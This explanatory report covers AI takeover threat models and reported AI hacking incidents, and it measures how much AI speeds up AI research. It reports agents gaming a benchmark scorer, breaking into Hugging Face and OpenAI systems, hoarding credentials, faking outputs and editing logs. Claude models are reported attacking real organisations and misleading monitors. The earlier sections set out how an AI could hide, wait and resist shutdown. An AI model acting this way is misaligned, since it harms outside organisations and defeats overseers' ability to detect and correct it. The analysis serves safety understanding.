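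An AI in Shulman's scenario would avoid much of the trilemma by working slowly and causing no visible effects. It would also differ from Gartzke's attackers, who strike a foreign country from outside. The AI would start inside systems that people depend on and want to expand, and it would gain tangible power by letting people keep building them. How much power it could gain this way depends on how much physical work still needs people. Carlsmith pointed out that an AI could control automated factories and weapons much more easily than ones that need human workers. In a country whose army was largely automated, controlling machines might come close to controlling territory, but no country has such an army yet.

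### Switching off an intruder

Shulman acknowledged that people could physically destroy an AI's servers unless it had either infrastructure that could survive without humans or control over human society. Data centres big enough for the most capable systems are few and easy to identify. For this reason, he expected a takeover to be most vulnerable in its earliest phase.

An AI could make itself harder to shut down by spreading copies of itself. In Carlsmith's example, a laboratory that noticed an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could shut it down, but an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate. In an extreme case, people might have to shut down the internet. But copies small enough to run on scattered ordinary machines would probably be weaker, and the strongest versions would still need large clusters of chips that investigators could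 find. Shulman also thought that an AI might deter people from destroying its servers by threatening mass deaths, though it would first need the means to carry out the threat.

Victims notice some intrusions. Hugging Face detected the attack when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, but OpenAI reportedly took about a week to discover that its own models were responsible (Ingram, *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*). Known cases also make detection look more reliable than it is, because an intrusion that nobody notices never becomes a known case. Patel later wrote that public evidence did not rule out that the agents had then set up lasting hidden deployments inside the company (quoted in The Peak, *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*). That possibility is a reason to investigate, but it is not evidence that they did so.

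A series of failed attempts by AI systems to gain power could make later attempts harder, because people may respond to the ones they notice. Carlsmith thought that AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people would contain the damage, then recall products, pass laws and tighten safety standards. He did not think this was guaranteed. More capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so the number of visible failures might fall even if the systems' goals had not improved.

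### Why an AI might wait

An AI that could predict this would have a reason to wait a long time before acting. Carlsmith wrote that a misaligned AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until the chance of success was worth the risk of discovery. In Shulman's version, people would meanwhile build the AI more computers and an automated industry. If they remained unaware of the AI's goals, the takeover might simply be a largely automated military disobeying its government's order.

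Waiting is also risky for an AI. Shulman mentioned that it might be found out during the delay, or that its developer might replace it with a newer system that had different goals. If an AI had a 1% chance of being found each month, it would have about a 79% chance of staying hidden for two years. At 5% a month, that chance would fall to about 29%. Developers can therefore make a long concealment unlikely even if some inspections are unreliable, provided that the inspections don't all rely on the same compromised computers.

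AI systems conspiring in secret would also have to keep doing good work. Shulman called their position "astonishingly difficult", because training pushes AI systems to perform well wherever people can judge the results. They might even have to write convincing plans for suppressing an AI rebellion. No human conspirators have worked under that kind of pressure. Much of it would disappear if the AI systems took over the computers used for training, so Shulman attached great importance to whether people still controlled those computers.

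### Hacking compared with other abilities

An exploratory essay from 2023 or later compared hacking with abilities from Carlsmith's list, one at a time, to try to work out how important hacking would be to a takeover. Its author set out to argue that hacking matters less than it seems.

| Ability | The essay's reasoning | Where the reasoning is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Hacking matters more, because staying hidden usually involves fake accounts, money laundering or something else illegal | Neither example has to involve hacking, and hacking itself depends on secrecy |
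| Social influence | Hacking helps an AI to fake official messages, but an AI could take over by influence alone | A takeover without hacking may be imaginable and still much less likely |
| Coordination among AI systems | Hacking matters more, because coordination alone cannot disempower people | Hacking alone may not be able to either |
| Destructive capacity | An AI could deceive a state or company into building weapons, so it might not need to hack anything | There is no estimate of which plan would be more likely to succeed |
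| Technology development | Hacking is only one technology among many | Any broad category will seem more important than one of its members |

These comparisons use different standards of importance. Coordination is treated as less important than hacking because coordination alone isn't enough for a takeover, but hacking is treated as less important than social influence because a takeover doesn't require hacking. An ability can be neither sufficient nor necessary and still make a takeover much more likely.

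The essay does not compare hacking with five other entries on Carlsmith's list: computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour and an AI's ability to enhance its own capabilities. Hacking could most directly supply the first three, so the essay leaves out much of hacking's value. The last is close to research acceleration, on which the essay says only that an AI could improve itself without hacking.

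After these comparisons, the essay says that no ability is likely to work alone, which is reasonable. It also says that handling hacking safely is perhaps the second most important problem in AI safety, after alignment. The comparisons do not support that ranking, because they cover only abilities that an AI might use. Ranking problems would also require considering how likely each danger is and how much people could do about it.

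The essay argues more convincingly that human hackers could steal the weights of a powerful model and recklessly improve it until the model took over. Hacking would then have led to an AI takeover even though no AI had done the hacking. The thieves might already have bank accounts, premises and chips, which an AI acting alone would find hard to get.

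## What AI systems have done in hacking, and how defence has kept up

An AI system may break into a computer because a person ordered it to, because it overreached by taking unauthorised steps to finish a legitimate task, or because it was seeking power by gathering money, access or computers to keep for its own purposes. Shulman's takeover scenario requires power-seeking, but the other two kinds of break-in also show how much AI systems can do and how quickly people notice. In the cases made public since November 2025, people directed an AI system in a serious espionage campaign, and AI systems repeatedly overreached on real computers. No public case shows an AI system seeking power for itself.

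### An espionage campaign directed by people

The best-known case of people directing an AI to hack became public in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the work, from scouting the targets to preparing data for removal, according to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) noted that the hackers got into only a few of the organisations.

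The 80–90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not of the decisions. People chose the targets and manipulated Claude into helping, so this was a human operation that used an unusual amount of machine labour. By Anthropic's own account, Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to verify its report.

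If Anthropic's figures are right, they suggest that a small team using AI could attack many more organisations at once than it could have without it. They don't show whether Claude could have run the campaign alone.

### What the models can do in tests

Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The company said engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning.

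The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, ran its own trials. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a protected system, it succeeded 73% of the time. It also became the first model to take over a whole simulated company network, which required 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. However, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out, nobody was defending the network or monitoring it for intruders.

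A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. It completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and a model that succeeds in 3 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The second simulation is better evidence of progress, because no earlier model had solved it.

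The institute also estimated in November 2025 that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says this might have been a one-time jump.

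In all these tests a person told the model to attack, so the results measure ability, not what a model would do unprompted. The tests also didn't show how a model would fare against defenders who were trying to stop it. An unplanned incident involving OpenAI's models in July 2026 provided some evidence on both points.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text called the flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed.

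OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and agents working on these rarely gave up. On 8 July one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board where agents in separate tests could help each other cheat. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

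*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to get the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and thought the automatic scorer might reject a flag obtained by cheating. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

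The fear was mistaken because OpenAI's version of the scorer only checked the flag. Many of the agents therefore had what they needed days before they stopped, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

The main intrusion took place over a weekend. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and some private data. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers.

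Hugging Face stopped the part of the attack on its own systems. Its AI software for sorting security warnings flagged the intrusion, and the company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 16 July it announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff began shutting down the tests. The next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI later locked away the research model's weights.

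OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, when the research models were still in training, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected system and wiped the board without understanding what it was. The tests resumed, and the agents soon had a new board.

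OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

This record bears on Christiano's forecast that the world would be better prepared for a hostile AI by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Hugging Face found and removed the intruders within days without any warning, while OpenAI took weeks despite several warnings and more information than anyone else. The tools for detecting the agents mostly existed, but the people who saw the early signs failed to pass them on or to understand them.

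### Claude's unauthorised actions

Anthropic disclosed similar but smaller incidents. While taking hacking tests that an outside partner had built, four versions of Claude attacked real organisations. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic described what each model had done:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.
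- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database.

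Anthropic at first called these incidents operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation. Its researchers restarted the models at various points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, and attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

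Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. METR is investigating independently, which matters because Anthropic was judging its own product and had already changed its mind once.

Newer models may be more careful. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

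Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, an AI system that reads other models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Plans to have AI systems police one another depend on monitors that cannot be misled by a confident but false explanation. Other safeguards did better, including a newer one that blocks dangerous actions before they happen.

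Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions a separate report by the UK institute that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that ends a task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access.

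On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published another report on unintended actions, this time including ordinary tasks on real websites. In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

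This case involved sending a form, not hacking, and a loophole in the instructions explains much of it. Other cases in the October report were closer to hacking. In those, models exploited flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that its owners charge for. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. The police complained that the company took two months to detect and report the tip.

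### How close this came to power-seeking

All the July and October cases were overreach, but some of the behaviour at OpenAI resembled the early stages of power-seeking. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". People who write about AI takeover have long predicted something like this, because an AI with almost any goal may find money, access and computing power useful, and so may seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

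The agents still had a narrow purpose, which was to use the access they gathered to get credit for test answers. Some got in each other's way, and others refused to take part, with one calling the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. An AI takeover would need agents that cooperated more reliably.

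Deception is harder to assess. In more than 7% of the records that METR and Redwood examined, agents had deliberately produced false outputs. Agents also tried to edit logs of their actions. Greenblatt reported that the known fakes were simple tests and that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer, but the same skills would be useful for deceiving people.

These investigations relied largely on the models' written reasoning, which can omit things that influence what a model does. They would also be most likely to miss an AI that was patiently hiding its goals. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the known incidents being takeover attempts, but much less against some system having takeover as a goal and waiting.

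### When more searching favours the defender

The incidents show what attackers can do with AI, but defenders can use the same models. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) asks who gains when both sides get better at finding flaws in software. It considers zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the people responsible for the software do not.

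Suppose that a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, also at random. Any flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being unknown to the defender, so the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's total first rises and then falls:

| Flaws found by each side | Zero days the attacker can expect |
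|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so the defender's work hardly affects the attacker. If the attacker has found 10 of 100 flaws, each new flaw the defender finds has a 10% chance of removing one of the attacker's zero days. That chance rises to 90% if the attacker has found 90. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has very few left to use.

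Garfinkel and Dafoe saw the same pattern in ground warfare. An army that can fortify only half its border leaves a gap where the enemy can concentrate its attack, but with twice the resources it could close that gap.

They discussed automated flaw-finding as an example and called its short-term effect ambiguous. Better tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, which may help attackers at first. But attackers and defenders with similar tools may find the same flaws, and any overlap helps the defender. They thought defenders would clearly win in the long run if their tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

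The model leaves out new flaws and treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. The second simplification is more serious, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the owners of the affected computers install it.

### A flood of reported flaws

By 2026 AI had made people much better at finding software flaws. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared the number of flaws reported in widely used software in 2025 with the number reported in part of 2026.

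| Software | Reported in all of 2025 | Reported in 2026 | 2026 reports linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

The rise in reported flaws is too large and widespread to be a fluke at one project, but it is unclear how much of it is due to AI. Reports linked to AI account for most of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL but very little of it at Microsoft, although many people who use AI may not mention it. METR also suggests that people may be spending far more on looking for flaws, some of them because they fear what AI will find. Anthropic alone said in April that it would donate up to $100 million in use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing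 flaws.

Many of the additional flaws are minor. Of the 36 reported at cURL in under six months of 2026, 22 had the lowest severity rating. But the other 14 were rated more serious, up from 2 in the whole of 2025.

The security company VulnCheck, whose figures METR cites, counted 10% more flaws that attackers had used in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose by 45%. Defenders may be finding flaws before attackers do. The count of used flaws could also be lagging, because attackers often use a flaw months or years after it becomes public, and some attacks go unnoticed.

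METR's study also found that mathematical discovery had accelerated somewhat, but that finding is now out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the discussion site LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. METR also tracked seven long-running records of improvement in algorithms, such as the strength of a chess program and the time needed to train a small language model, and found no clear acceleration.

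The study suggested several possible reasons for this difference. AI may be better suited to some problems than others, people may spend more on some of them, or AI companies may be keeping improved algorithms secret. Flaws in software may also be easier to count. AI contributed to two of the seven records, but none of its contributions was unusually large. Whatever the reason, a sharp rise in AI-assisted hacking does not imply an equal rise in AI-assisted AI research.

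### Why slow repairs matter more than the number of flaws

A rising count of known flaws could be good or bad for security. The flaws were already there, and finding them is the first step towards fixing them, but attackers can exploit the ones that remain unfixed.

We can see the effect by changing one assumption in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Suppose that, of the flaws the defender finds, owners repair only 70% before an attacker can use them. If each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has 32.5 usable ones instead of 25. If each side finds all 100, the attacker has 30 instead of none. More searching can't eliminate those 30, because the defender has already found them and the owners haven't repaired them in time.

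The real situation may be worse, because a public fix shows everyone that the old version is unsafe. Even attackers who cannot find flaws themselves could then try the 30 open flaws on computers that have not been updated. As AI shortens the time between learning of a flaw and using it, owners who update every few months are exposed for longer.

Faster updating is also risky, because a hurried repair can break the system it is meant to protect. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that a cyberattack caused them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A hospital or power company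 that must stay online may reasonably wait until others have tested a repair, but it remains exposed in the meantime.

Defenders need to respond quickly to intrusions as well as to flaws. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. The leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender examining an attack from an attacker preparing one, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI had reduced the attacking agents' safeguards for the test, so refusals did not hinder the attack.

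OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they receive the most severe kind of alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. If this rule had applied on 27 June, the test might have stopped two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

### Proving that flaws are absent

Defenders could avoid part of the repair problem by releasing software that lacks certain flaws. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a particular property, and have another program check every step of the proof. This is called formal verification, and it used to take too much expert work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

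In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project. Claude sometimes found bugs that made the desired property false, and fixed them before proving it. One set of proofs shows that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

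In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a proof reduces N, the number of flaws available to either side, and the attacker cannot get round this by searching harder. But each proof covers only the property someone chose to prove, under the conditions they assumed. It offers no protection against a stolen password, or against somebody connecting a test environment to the internet by mistake, as happened when Claude attacked real organisations. Owners also have to install the verified version, so the benefits arrive no faster than those of any other update.

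### Repairing encryption

Updates are slowest where many systems share one design, and encryption is the most important example. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions, which are meant to be too hard even for quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system, and the fourth describes a new attack. Another program has checked the proofs. Anthropic had the model do this research and published the results itself, so nothing in this case suggests overreach or power-seeking.

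The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. This time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers want attacks to take. Such an algorithm can still be much too slow to use in practice, and running this one would require a quantum computer.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice-based standards that the United States has adopted. The group expects the attack to improve, and still advises organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

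A separate concern arose the same week, after Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography now in use, without publishing the details. US officials urged a faster switch to newer systems but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The New York Times reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

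The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. It did not announce a pause. Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

Secrecy gives defenders time, but nobody can know how much. Replacing an encryption standard takes years because browsers, banks, phones and government networks around the world must be updated. An attacker can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once someone finds a way to break the encryption, and later repairs would not protect those copies. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She reasoned that no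 one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the companies' restrictions will protect people only if organisations replace the weak systems before somebody else finds the same weaknesses.

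## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and interpret the results. This matters for takeover only to the extent that it makes AI capabilities improve faster. That speedup is hard to measure because research progress, unlike software flaws or break-ins, has no natural unit to count.

Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. A team with a labour uplift of four will improve its models less than four times as fast, because experiments still take computing power and time, and many ideas fail however quickly they are tested. Most of the published evidence is about how fast researchers work, or just how busy they and their AI agents are. Much less of it is about how fast models improve, which is what would put one developer ahead of the rest.

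### What researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The company thought the true uplift was somewhat lower but found the answer plausible. By November, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times from unreleased models, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

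To answer such a question, people must imagine doing the same projects without AI, and some have little recent experience of working that way. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objected that the survey mostly captured "vibes" and did not match any particular definition of uplift. He would have expected powerful AI much sooner if he had believed the figure.

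Anthropic had also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, this time to help argue that the danger from automated research was very low. In a review of that report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the danger was very low, but based this on other evidence. Unreliable surveys can therefore mislead whether a company uses them to show that its research is speeding up or that there is little to worry about.

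### Code and activity

Counts of code are more reliable than people's reports of their own productivity. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

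Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Still, output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so the later rise does reflect some change. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably not have had an engineer work on them for that long, so the estimate probably overstates the time saved.

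Faster coding also speeds up only the part of research that consists of coding. Suppose that a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and AI makes this eight times faster. The same week's work would then take about 74% as long, and the researcher would be 1.36 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would bring the figure only to 1.43. (The 30% is invented, and AI helps with other parts of the job too.)

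OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest users' bills at $23,000 a day. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, so they count wasted agent time the same as productive time.

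The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August. That is closer to research output, but the company had much more computing power than in early 2025 and might have run more experiments anyway. Falling demand for help from colleagues may be more informative. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on a main internal channel, and one team has stopped holding regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments because so few people came. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers might be asking these questions instead.

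### Time horizons

Tests with fixed tasks avoid counting useless activity, because they record only whether a model solves each task. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a similar measure for hacking.

METR has people with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, it fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

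p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which p = 0.5), and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the AI's, and the AI may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would.

Anthropic's account gives these horizons for its own models:

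| Model | Period | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Time horizon estimates, such as METR's first estimate of about 50 minutes for Sonnet 3.7, depend on the tasks and the method, but the general trend is clear. Horizons used to double about every seven months, and Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts that growth will slow again once companies spend a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because they will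 no longer be able to expand it so quickly.

A horizon at 50% success is a poor guide to whether an AI can be left to work alone. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours at 50% success but only 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. If the same curve holds for shorter tasks, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person about five minutes. A 50% success rate may be enough for a researcher who can check the result quickly, but not for someone launching an expensive training run.

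The longest horizons are also the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what these tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, so a precise horizon for the newest models would mean little.

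### Success on real research work

METR favours software tasks partly because they have clear success criteria and let an agent check its own work. Research inside a company is messier, because an engineer may not know what a good result looks like or may leave out much of what the agent needs to know.

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from the company's November update:

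| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Within seven months, success roughly doubled in the shorter group and nearly tripled in the longer one. But the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, even though leading models had reached a benchmark horizon of at least 16 hours that spring. Success also varied widely by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

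Google has also published internal data, in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the two companies' data with horizons predicted from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

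In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of a researcher's work, but it may also make the agents look worse than they are. Researchers can step in because they have changed their minds or want to save time, and an agent that needed one hint in a six-hour task may still have saved most of the six hours.

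Companies also judge success in different ways. At Anthropic, an AI judge rated 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems as successful in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures both rely on AI to assess other AI systems' work, and both change when researchers start giving AI different tasks.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still producing the required results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

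The jump from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is a large improvement at a real part of the job. But it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its main models 52 times as fast, because engineers have already spent years making the code for those models efficient. METR's study of discovery found no clear acceleration in a public record for training a small language model, which people had also worked hard to improve. A human working for weeks might also get well beyond a 4-fold speedup.

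In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but they had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the humans, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

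Models' ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that models are getting better at this, because they were all tested on the same cases. But a win rate above 50% does not show that a model has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

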